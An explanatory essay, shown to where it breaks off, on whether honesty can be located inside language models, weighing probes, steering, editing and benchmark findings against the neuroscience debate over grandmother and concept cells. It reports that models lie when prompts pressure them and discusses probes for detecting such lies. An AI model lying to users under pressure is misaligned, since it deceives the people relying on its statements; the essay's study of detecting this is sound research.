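# Whether Honesty Can Be Localized Inside a Neural Network, in Light of the Grandmother Cell Debate

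## What "honesty" and "location" mean in a network

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of its false statements come from faulty learning. Others contradict the answers the same model gives when nothing in the question pushes it to mislead, and people reasonably call those lies. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have searched for the part of a model that determines whether it lies. If they found it, they could monitor it to detect lies or alter it so that the model lies less.

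Researchers disagree about where honesty is located in a network. Some point to single neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will give a plausible but false answer. Others point to one direction, a fixed pattern across all the numbers in a model's internal state, along which honest and dishonest statements separate. A third group thinks that different kinds of dishonesty depend on different mechanisms. One general direction and many specific ones may coexist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports both, and found that the specific ones did more to change behaviour. Neuroscientists had a similar dispute earlier over the "grandmother cell", a neuron that would respond to one particular person or object (*Local vs distributed representations*, 2024).

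These answers mean little until we define honesty and specify what would count as locating it in a network.

### Honesty, truthfulness and hallucination

Suppose a man mistakenly believes that Sydney, not Canberra, is the capital of Australia. If he answers "Sydney", he is wrong but honest. If he tells a rival "Canberra" to make her lose a quiz, he is being dishonest even though the answer is true, because he believes it is false. Suppose instead that a language model has no settled belief about the population of a small Australian town and confidently gives a wrong figure. This kind of plausible false answer is called a hallucination, and it need not contradict anything the model believes.

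So honesty is asserting what one believes and not asserting what one believes false, while truthfulness is asserting what is in fact true, whatever one believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote the strict versions as three implications, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.
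- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A truthful system need not be both honest and undeluded, as the quiz player's "Canberra" shows. A system that never states or believes anything meets all three conditions, so refusing every question is little evidence that a model is honest. A model that hallucinates a figure without any belief about it fails the strict condition for honesty, because it states something it does not believe, though few people would say that it lied.

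All this assumes that a network has beliefs, or something that can stand in for them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. Each of their 1,500 test cases has a proposition with a known answer and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it is yes-or-no. They measure honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the neutral answer, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the model counts as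 having no belief about the proposition, and its statement cannot count as a lie.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, which suggests that a model can know more and also lie more. The models are from early 2025 and the lie rates are out of date, but the method is not.

Honesty is a relation between a belief and a statement, so a part of the network that only tracks whether a sentence is true does not track honesty. A detector trained on true and false sentences about capitals would not flag the quiz player's "Canberra". If every false sentence in an experiment is also a lie, the experiment cannot distinguish a truth detector from an honesty detector.

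### The parts of a transformer

The models here are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its final value determines which next token the model gives the highest probability.

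A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or feedforward block). Attention heads move information between tokens: a head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. The MLP works on each token separately. Its hidden units are the neurons. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the block multiplies the stream x by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function g to each resulting number on its own, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out:

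neuron activations = g(x W_in), and output = g(x W_in) W_out.

Each neuron therefore produces one number, which scales a fixed vector that the block adds to the stream. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in all.

Researchers work on these parts in three main ways. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products, and classifies the statement as honest if the sum passes a threshold. Steering changes the activations while the model runs. A common method subtracts the average activation on dishonest examples from the average on honest ones to get a direction d, then adds a multiple α of d to the activation h, giving h + αd. Editing changes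 the weights, so the effect lasts.

Steering and editing are more alike than they seem. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that the simplest kind of weight edit, a rank-one change to a layer's output matrix, amounts to adding a fixed direction to the stream, with a strength that depends on the input.

### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

Local coding uses one neuron to encode a concept, whereas distributed coding uses a pattern across several neurons. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces this distinction to the 1980s. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates it with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object, and the "red circle" neuron represents nothing else. A sparse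 code can use eight, one per colour and one per shape. Two neurons are then active for each object, and the "red" neuron is active for all four red objects. A fully distributed code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have sixteen combinations, but no single neuron then means much by itself.

A smaller example with four neurons is enough for most of the argument about honesty. Let t be +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and suppose the neurons encode t in one of two ways.

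| | Localist code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (t, 0, 0, 0) | (t/2, t/2, t/2, t/2) |
| Weights of a suitable linear probe | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Probe's reading | t | t |
| Reading after removal of the first neuron | 0 | 3t/4 |

The probe reads t perfectly from both codes, so its success doesn't show which code the network uses. Ablation, which means switching a part off, distinguishes them. Switching off the first neuron removes t from the localist code. The distributed code still gives 3t/4, which always has the right sign, and a probe retrained on the three remaining neurons would recover t exactly.

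Yet the two codes differ only by a rotation. Multiply the localist activations, written as a column, by the matrix

```
R = 1/2 ×  | 1   1   1   1 |
           | 1  -1   1  -1 |
           | 1   1  -1  -1 |
           | 1  -1  -1   1 |
```

and the result is (t/2, t/2, t/2, t/2). Multiply by R again and the localist code comes back. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so any linear probe for one code has an exact counterpart for the other. Olah calls a rotated local code a "trivial" kind of distributed representation for this reason. It is spread over four neurons but it still lies along one direction, and anyone who removes that direction, instead of a neuron, removes t completely.

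The disagreement between "single neurons" and "one direction" is at least partly about the choice of axes. The view that honesty depends on many mechanisms is about more than that, because if lies about facts vary along one direction and flattery varies independently along another, no rotation of the axes will merge them into one.

### Why the choice of axes matters

In an MLP, the function g acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations can change what the network computes. If rotation never did, it would be pointless to ask whether a neuron or a direction carries honesty.

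For example, the second neuron could carry s, which is +1 when the text is in English and −1 when it is not. The localist code is then (t, s, 0, 0), and R turns it into ((t+s)/2, (t−s)/2, (t+s)/2, (t−s)/2). A common choice for g replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For a true statement in French, t = 1 and s = −1. Applying g to the localist activations (1, −1, 0, 0) gives (1, 0, 0, 0), so the −1 is lost. The rotated activations are (0, 1, 0, 1), which g leaves unchanged, so rotating them back recovers (1, −1, 0, 0). The same function has different effects on the same information because the axes are different.

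Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for these axes and warn that a privileged basis does not guarantee that any neuron lines up with a concept. In their account, a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which they call superposition. A neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, which makes it polysemantic.

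The residual stream has no built-in axes. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, apply the matching rotation to those matrices, and have a model that behaves identically. The 300th number in the residual stream therefore need not stand for anything in particular, and it makes more sense to ask what a direction stands for.

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) adjusted a normalization step that might have favoured certain axes in a model with 200 million parameters, but the large values remained. They then rotated all the weights at random, and the model's error hardly changed, so it did not need its original axes. They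 tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with models trained by plain gradient descent, which showed no favoured axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) still gives the same explanation. The large coordinates look like a side effect of training, and nothing in these experiments suggests that one of them represents honesty.

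### Four tests of a location

Someone who says that honesty has a location in a network may be making any of four claims.

- Prediction: the part's activity predicts whether the model is being honest.
- Specificity: the part responds to honesty and to nothing else.
- Causal effect: changing the part changes how honest the model is.
- Uniqueness: no other part would do as well.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, complain that papers in the field often gather evidence for one kind of claim and then assert another. They give "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question with no precise target. In their scheme, a successful probe supports only the claim that one can decode a property from a layer. A successful intervention supports the claim that intervening on a part changes behaviour under the conditions tested,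 but not that the part is *the* mechanism.

The four neurons show how easily some of these claims can be true while others are false. The first neuron of the rotated code has the value (t+s)/2, which is 1 or 0 when t is +1 and 0 or −1 when t is −1. Prediction is usually scored by the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If all four combinations of t and s are equally common, this neuron scores a true statement above a false one in three-quarters of pairs and ties in the rest, for an AUROC of 0.875. Its AUROC for English is also 0.875, so the truth score alone could make it look like a respectable truth neuron even though it predicts language equally well.

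A neuron can be perfectly specific and still have no effect on the output. If every later layer gives the first neuron in (t, 0, 0, 0) a weight of zero, that neuron still predicts t and responds to nothing else, but changing its value does not change the output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports something similar in real models. Holding one of the neurons most selective for a concept, such as Paris, at a fixed value made the text worse and did not make the concept appear. Adding a direction spread over many units did make it appear, steering a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower.

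A neuron can also affect the output without predicting anything. The second neuron in (t, 0, 0, 0) is always 0, so it has no predictive value, but if a later layer uses it, forcing it to 1 will change the output. Steering and editing always carry this risk, since both can push a network into states it never reaches by itself.

Uniqueness is the claim researchers most often leave untested. Suppose a later layer reads t from the distributed code using the same weights as the probe. Removing any one of the four neurons weakens the signal to 3t/4, so each has a causal effect but none is unique. Even a localist code can lack a unique location for t if the network keeps two copies, as in (t, t, 0, 0). A part may also be unique without being specific. If one neuron holds t + s/2 and the others hold nothing, it is the only place to read or change t, and it predicts t perfectly, but it also responds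 to the language of the text.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already pointed out that a successful edit does not show that the edited location was necessary, or the best one to choose. Wang and Veitch tested this on truthfulness, using questions that invite common misconceptions. Their model had 1,024 attention heads, and they used probes to pick the 16 that best separated true answers from false ones. The best possible edit at those heads made the model about as truthful as retraining its attention output weights in every layer did. But the best edits at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, so the first result is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the heads the probes picked. They then edited 24 heads one at a time and found five that each matched the full retraining alone, though none of the five had scored well on the probes.

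The neurons that predict hallucination have a milder form of the same problem. Cavus and colleagues confirmed that these neurons are predictive, and that switching them off has a small effect that switching off random neurons from the same layers does not reproduce. But 19 of the 22 neurons they selected correlated above 0.7 with some neuron outside the selection, so the procedure could easily have picked others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) likewise found that several different circuits (sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation) could reproduce a network's behaviour without error.

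Finding one good alternative refutes a claim of uniqueness, but supporting the claim requires searching through the alternatives. There are more than 10^34 possible sets of 16 heads out of 1,024, so in practice researchers can only sample them.

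## The grandmother cell debate in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the problem of untested alternatives long before anyone looked for honesty in a language model. In half an hour with a patient, they can show about a hundred pictures and record from a few dozen of the around one billion cells in a brain region. Occasionally, one of those cells fires for pictures of one person and for nobody else in the set. Neuroscientists have argued for more than fifty years about whether such a cell represents that person.

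### Gnostic neurons and mother cells

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain has single neurons for faces, hands, places and other things that people recognize as wholes. He called them gnostic neurons. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the proposal to three lines of work. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to more and more specific patterns, and Konorski supposed that the progression continued beyond the stages they had studied. Damage to the inferior temporal cortex, low on the side of the brain, impaired monkeys' ability to tell objects apart by sight. And some people with brain injuries lose one kind of recognition, such as the ability to recognize faces. Konorski predicted that gnostic neurons would cluster in fields, including one for faces, and Gross finds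 Konorski's map of these fields remarkably close to the modern one.

The more famous name, "grandmother cell", came from a joke Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, in whatever form she appears. The surgeon removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy still understands what a mother is but can't remember his own. He remembers a red dress moving around the house, but not who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

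Gross's definition allows many grandmother cells for the same grandmother, provided that they all respond to her and to nothing else. Lettvin's story also involves many cells, since the surgeon had to remove thousands. The requirement that the cells respond to nothing else makes the idea controversial, but critics have often attacked a cruder version, in which each object has exactly one cell and the death of that cell would erase your concept of your grandmother.

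Horace Barlow's 1972 "neuron doctrine" was more cautious. He thought a single cell could not represent everything one perceives in a grandmother, and proposed that a small number of "cardinal" cells do so together. The name alludes to the single "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined in 1890 as the seat of consciousness, since there are more cardinals than popes. Barlow later took a stronger position. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes him as writing in 2009 that grandmother cells exist and that researchers can now study them reliably.

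Some of the dispute comes from loose wording. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that writers used "grandmother cell" for two very different things: a cell that responds to a person's own grandmother and a cell that responds to grandmothers in general. In the early 1970s, Gross and his colleagues found cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively for faces or hands, and Konorski saw them as confirming his theory. But even the most selective face cells usually also fired, more weakly, for several other faces. Gross took this as a sign that a particular face corresponds to a pattern of firing across a specialized group of cells.

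### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Researchers found better candidates for grandmother cells in people. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start, and researchers can add fine wires that pick up the firing of nearby cells. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings made this way in eight patients. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

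The team began with a screening session in which a patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. The team quickly identified which pictures had made any cell fire. In a later session, they showed three to eight views of each person or thing in those pictures, mixed with other pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face. A cell counted as responding to a picture if its firing exceeded its average resting rate by more than five standard deviations and included at least two spikes.

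They recorded 993 "units", of which 343 were single cells and 650 were mixtures of a few cells whose spikes the software could not separate. Only 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of just 2.8% of the pictures. The team called 51 of them invariant because they responded to different views of the same person or thing.

One cell in a patient's left hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, averaging 4.85 spikes per showing compared with 0.02 at rest. It did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures, which included some of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Its firing distinguished the pictures of Aniston by herself from the others with an AUROC of 1.00. In another patient, a cell in the right hippocampus fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and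 the written words "Halle Berry", but not for pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. Her face and her written name share no visual features, so the cell seemed to respond to who she is.

Such cells were a minority. In the sessions that included written names, the team found eight units that responded selectively to both a person or thing and its name. A third example, recorded from a mixture of cells, is more relevant to honesty. The unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the response matched the patient's belief even where it was wrong.

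Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or objects, and the patients had seen only a tiny fraction of everything they could recognize. The team had also found the Aniston cell with a set of only about a hundred pictures, which would have taken extraordinary luck if every cell responded to exactly one person or object.

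### How many things one cell responds to

To quantify this appeal to luck, suppose that a patient knows 10,000 people and things and that each cell responds to just one of them. A hundred pictures would then cover 1% of what the patient knows, so about one cell in a hundred should respond to one of the pictures.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, examined 1,425 units from 34 sessions, with an average of 88 pictures per session. If each unit responded to only one picture in 10,000, about 13 units would be expected to respond to any of the pictures shown, but an average of 7.9 responded in each session, or about 270 in all.

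Their method estimates a quantity they call sparseness, written a: the fraction of all the things a person can recognize that make a given cell fire. For a strict grandmother cell a is 1/U, where U is the number of recognizable things, and for a fully distributed code a is about 1/2. If a cell responds to s pictures out of S, and if every value of a was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

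f(a | s) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s),

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. For one response to 100 pictures, this curve peaks at a = 1%. The same result is about 37 times likelier from a cell that responds to 1% of things than from one that responds to one thing in 10,000.

The numbers below, which follow from the same binomial model, show why selective cells alone are poor evidence for grandmother cells.

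| Things a cell responds to, out of 10,000 | Chance that it responds to any of 100 pictures | Share of responding cells that respond to exactly one picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 23 | 21% | 89% |
| 54 | 42% | 76% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A cell that responds to 54 different things will usually look like a grandmother cell if it responds at all. The first three rows differ in how often a researcher finds any responsive cell, so the cells that don't respond matter as much as those that do.

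For a whole session, Waydo and colleagues used a more elaborate formula that also accounts for cells that never responded. With the threshold of five standard deviations, their average estimate of *a* was 0.54%, and the most likely value was 0.23%. A looser threshold of three standard deviations gave 1.2% and 0.70%. They concluded that *a* is most likely between 0.2% and 1%. If the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, 0.54% means that roughly five million respond to a typical stimulus. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to 50 to 150 of them.

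The model's fit is imperfect. At a sparseness of 0.54%, it predicts an average of 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 response-evoking pictures per session, but the actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. About the right number of pictures drew responses, but from half as many cells, so each cell must have responded to more pictures on average than the model predicts. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good. However, the model assumes that all cells have the same sparseness, and this mismatch would be expected if some cells respond to many things and others to hardly any.

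An average measure of sparseness can hide differences between cells. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin (2006) offered a way to estimate how sparseness varies across the population. They also argued that, contrary to the usual impression, grandmother cells could store information efficiently, but only alongside other cells that represent the input in a distributed way.

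Two biases would make the code look less sparse than it is. Most cells near an electrode stay silent during a session and are never counted, and patients see pictures of things they know especially well. Waydo and colleagues advise treating their figures as an upper bound. However, some of the unresponsive cells may have nothing to do with recognizing things, and excluding half of them raises the average estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%. In *Sparse but not "Grandmother-cell" coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried estimated that about two in every thousand neurons, or about two million, respond to a given familiar thing, and again that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 things.

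Waydo and colleagues allow, however, that these cells may signal how recently the patient encountered something, or how familiar it is. The cells would then deal with only the few hundred things the patient is currently keeping track of in memory, and each cell might respond to one or a few of them. Such cells would be much closer to grandmother cells, although each thing would still activate millions of neurons.

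### What counts as one thing

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended the hypothesis in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*. His best argument is that a cell can respond to several things and still stand for only one. He illustrated this with a well-known computer model of reading that has one unit for each word. When the model reads "blur", the unit for "blur" becomes strongly active, and the unit for "blue" becomes partly active because the words share letters. Someone who recorded from the "blue" unit would see it respond to both words and might wrongly conclude that it stands for both.

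Bowers distinguishes between what a cell responds to and what it "codes for", so a cell that fires strongly for Aniston and weakly for a similar-looking actress could still be an Aniston cell.

Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that Bowers had never defined "codes for". They suggested that he must mean where the network keeps its knowledge, which is in the connections between units. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word lies in the connections of a single unit. If that unit is removed, the model no longer treats "time" as a word, although it still detects all four letters. Recording which cells are active cannot establish what happens when one is removed.

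They added that a code is localist only relative to some set of things. The middle layer of the reading model has one unit for each letter in each position. This layer is a localist code for letters but a distributed code for words, because each word activates several letter units and each unit is active for many words.

Their hardest question for Bowers was what a grandmother cell is supposed to represent. A grandmother is an easy case because she is one person whom her grandchild sees repeatedly. But people also recognize a piece of toast they have never seen before and will never see again, and no cell can already be dedicated to that slice. A cell for toast in general cannot distinguish burnt toast from buttered toast, and wherever one stops adding cells for finer distinctions, some distinction left out will sometimes matter. If there is instead a cell for every slice a person has ever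 eaten, recognizing a new slice will draw on many cells at once, which is a distributed code.

Bowers answered that the theory needs a cell only for each class of things a person can already identify. If McClelland cannot tell one of the tulips on his dining table from the others, a general tulip cell is enough. Other cells, at all levels of the visual system, could represent how the individual tulip looks. This is a fair defence of a localist code for recognition, but it is also a large concession, because most of what McClelland sees when he looks at his tulip is then represented by cells other than the tulip cell.

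The two sides also disagreed about the 50 to 150 things. Bowers suggested that they might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the estimate concerns distinct things, and that a strict grandmother code with a sparseness of at least 0.2% could cover at most 1/0.002 = 500 of them. People recognize many thousands of things, so this seems decisive for recognition in general, but less so if the cells keep track of only a few hundred things at a time, a possibility that Waydo and colleagues left open.

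### Faces as points in a space

Seven years later Chang and Tsao claimed to have ruled out grandmother cells for faces altogether. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), they described each face by 50 numbers for its shape and appearance, so that it became a point x in a 50-dimensional space. They then recorded from about 200 face cells in monkeys. Each cell's firing rate rose steadily along one axis of the space, roughly as

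firing rate = w · x + b,

where w is the cell's own axis and b is a constant. This has the same form as the linear probes that researchers train on language models. It also makes a surprising prediction. Take any change v at right angles to the axis, so that w · v = 0. The faces x and x + v should produce the same firing rate even if they look nothing alike. Chang and Tsao constructed such faces, and the cells did respond to them identically. A cell like this cannot identify anyone by itself, but the whole set of cells specified a face so precisely that Chang and Tsao could reconstruct it.

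Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, objected that the experiment had not tested the theory. The theory is about familiar things, and the monkeys did not know the people whose faces they saw. When Quian Quiroga's team looked for selective cells, they deliberately showed patients people and places the patients knew well.

He is right about that, and the axis code is compatible with a localist code further downstream. Suppose that a later cell takes a weighted sum of the 200 face cells' outputs and fires only when the total passes a threshold. With the right weights and threshold, it could respond to one familiar face and ignore almost all others. It would then be a grandmother cell whose input is a distributed code. Chang and Tsao's result is good evidence about how one part of the monkey's visual cortex handles faces, but not about what the cells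 downstream do with them.

Bowers also endorsed a criticism by Rossion and Taubert (2017), who warned that a linear decoder may recover faces from cells that are not important for recognizing faces. A good reconstruction shows only that the information is available to the researcher's decoder.

### Concept cells and feature neurons

Most researchers now call the cells that Quian Quiroga's team found "concept cells". Some respond to a person's picture, written name and spoken name alike. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes them as building blocks for memories of particular events. On this view, one group of cells in the hippocampus stands for a friend and another for a café, and when you meet the friend in the café, some of the cells come to respond to both. The cells carry few perceptual details but point to other parts of the brain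 where the details are stored.

This explains why the pictures that make a cell fire are often connected in odd ways. One neuron responded to Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A third responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*. A cell may also start responding to a new picture within hours if experimenters pair it with one that already makes the cell fire. A label based on the picture that a cell responds to most strongly is therefore likely to become outdated.

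Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a rival explanation for the same responses, in which some cells in the amygdala and hippocampus are "feature neurons" that respond to faces with shared visual features. If each face is a point in a space of such features, a feature neuron fires for faces within some region of that space. It could therefore fire for two actors because they look alike. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus* (2025) extends the idea from faces to objects, with recordings from 3,173 neurons in four experiments. The regions of feature space it reports also predicted responses to new pictures.

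Arruda and Quian Quiroga are unconvinced by the face study. It showed each picture only once and counted a response whenever firing rose two standard deviations above baseline. If a cell's firing varied from trial to trial along a bell curve, about 2.3% of trials would cross that threshold by chance, which is four times the share of things that a concept cell is thought to respond to. They also find the regions convoluted and arbitrary, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. Cells that responded to a single identity did so after 438 milliseconds on average, which they take as a sign of memory because the brain has normally finished processing a face's appearance long before then.

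The delay is a good argument against a role in early vision, but a memory signal could still depend on appearance. False alarms should scatter across the feature space, so they do not easily explain regions that predict responses to new pictures. Visual features cannot explain a response to a written name. Some cells do respond to names, but they are a minority. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 314 that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 of these also responded to the corresponding name. The other 228 could include feature neurons, so both accounts may be right about different cells.

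Those 314 units are weaker evidence for grandmother cells than they appear, because of how Niediek and colleagues selected them. They chose at most twelve pictures that had already drawn responses and made them into a story for the patient to learn. They then left out 25 units that responded to more than one picture. They also note that any of the unresponsive units might have been a concept cell if the patient had seen the right thing.

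### What happens when researchers interfere

All these recordings concern what a cell's activity predicts. To find out whether the brain uses that activity, researchers have to change it.

In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex where each neuron fires most for movement in one direction. Monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported which way the dots were going. During some trials, the experimenters passed a small current through a cluster of neurons that all preferred the same direction, and the monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction.

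This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. If the neurons had only fired along with movement, stimulating them would not have made the monkeys report more movement in the neurons' preferred direction. But the current reached many cells at once, so the experiment supports a code carried by a group. It also does not show whether other cells could have produced the same shift.

In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) tested whether rats could detect the firing of a single neuron. They first trained rats to respond when they felt a weak current in the brain area that handles whisker touch. They then placed a fine pipette against one neuron and made only that neuron fire a short burst. The rats responded more often than on trials with no stimulation. The effect was small, with stimulation inducing a response in about 5%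 of trials on average, and it varied greatly from cell to cell. It was stronger for neurons that probably inhibit their neighbours than for those that probably excite them.

So one neuron among millions can change what an animal does, which means single cells are not always too weak to matter. This does not show that the neuron represents anything in particular, because the rats had learned to report that they felt something, and the experimenters could not ask them what. In the terms used for language models, this is a causal effect without evidence of specificity.

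Nobody has shown the equivalent for a concept cell, such as making a person think of Jennifer Aniston by stimulating the right neuron, and the anatomy would make it difficult. Neighbouring neurons in MT prefer similar directions of motion, so a current that spreads still delivers a consistent signal. In the medial temporal lobe, neighbouring neurons respond to unrelated things, so a current would activate cells for Aniston, a spider and the Tower of Pisa at once.

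Brain damage provides another test. In the 1950s, surgeons treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. He could no longer form new memories of events, but he did about as well as healthy people on tests of perception and general knowledge, apart from subtle problems that researchers later attributed to damage outside the region. Concept cells therefore seem unnecessary for perceiving a face, even when their firing predicts perfectly whose face it is. They probably matter for memory, however. Niediek and colleagues found that concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more while patients were recalling the item that each cell responded to most strongly, before its picture appeared.

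*Grandmother cells: Much ado about nothing* goes further and argues that grandmother cells may exist but do little or nothing for recognition. Its main evidence is a study in which Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Some of these neurons were finely tuned to a category, but leaving them out of the analysis did not change how well the remaining neurons could sort pictures into categories. According to the abstract, there are also no reported cases of people who have lost the ability to recognize just one highly familiar thing.

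Both points are weaker evidence against grandmother cells than they seem. Thomas and colleagues removed the selective neurons from a data set, not from a monkey. Their result shows that other cells also carried the information, but the monkey's brain might still have relied on the selective ones. To erase a patient's recognition of one person and no one else, a stroke would have to destroy millions of cells while sparing the cells around them that respond to other people. Real injuries are not that selective, so we should not expect to see such patients whether or not grandmother cells exist. The proper test would be to remove only those cells from a living brain, which has been done only in Lettvin's fictional story.

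### Inferring a code from selective cells

In the laboratory, the Aniston cell had an AUROC of 1.00, but this measured only how well it separated pictures of her from 80 other pictures. If the cell responds to 54 of the 10,000 things the person knows, as the average estimate implies, and the person is equally likely to encounter any of the 10,000, then the chance that Aniston is the cause when the cell fires is 1 in 54, or about 2%.

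Suppose a second cell also responds to Aniston and to 53 other things. If the other things that activate the two cells are unrelated, only about 0.3 things besides Aniston should activate both. With a third such cell, the expected number that activate all three falls below 0.002. A handful of cells could therefore identify her almost with certainty, although none of them is dedicated to her. Real cells would identify her somewhat less reliably, because related things such as Aniston and Kudrow tend to activate the same cells. Still, a sparse code can produce highly selective cells without any grandmother cells, so decoding a concept from a few cells is weak evidence that those cells represent only that concept.

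Testing more things reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. If a cell stays silent for 100 randomly chosen things, we can be 95% confident only that it responds to less than about 3% of everything else, which could still be 300 things out of 10,000. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, a researcher would have to test about 30,000 different things and get no response to any of them. That is more things than many people are thought to be able to recognize.

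Researchers who study language models have much better access to their subject than neuroscientists do. They can record every neuron while a model reads millions of texts, and they can switch off any set of neurons and then restore it. But these methods don't easily settle Plaut and McClelland's question about toast. Before researchers can establish that a neuron responds only to honesty, they have to decide which statements count as honest and which differences between them matter. A neuron might respond to every lie about geography in a test and to none of the true answers, yet not respond when the model flatters its user, and more questions about geography would never reveal that.

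## Lying and honesty in the human brain

Concept cells respond to people and objects, but a cell that signalled honesty would need information about both what someone believes and what they say. Researchers have recorded human neurons that carry information about beliefs, but the patients in those recordings were not lying. Most of the evidence on lying comes from brain scans and brain stimulation, which measure or affect huge numbers of cells at once.

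### Neurons that carry information about beliefs

*Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from 212 neurons in 11 patients who were awake during brain surgery, mostly for tremor or Parkinson's disease. The neurons were in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds.

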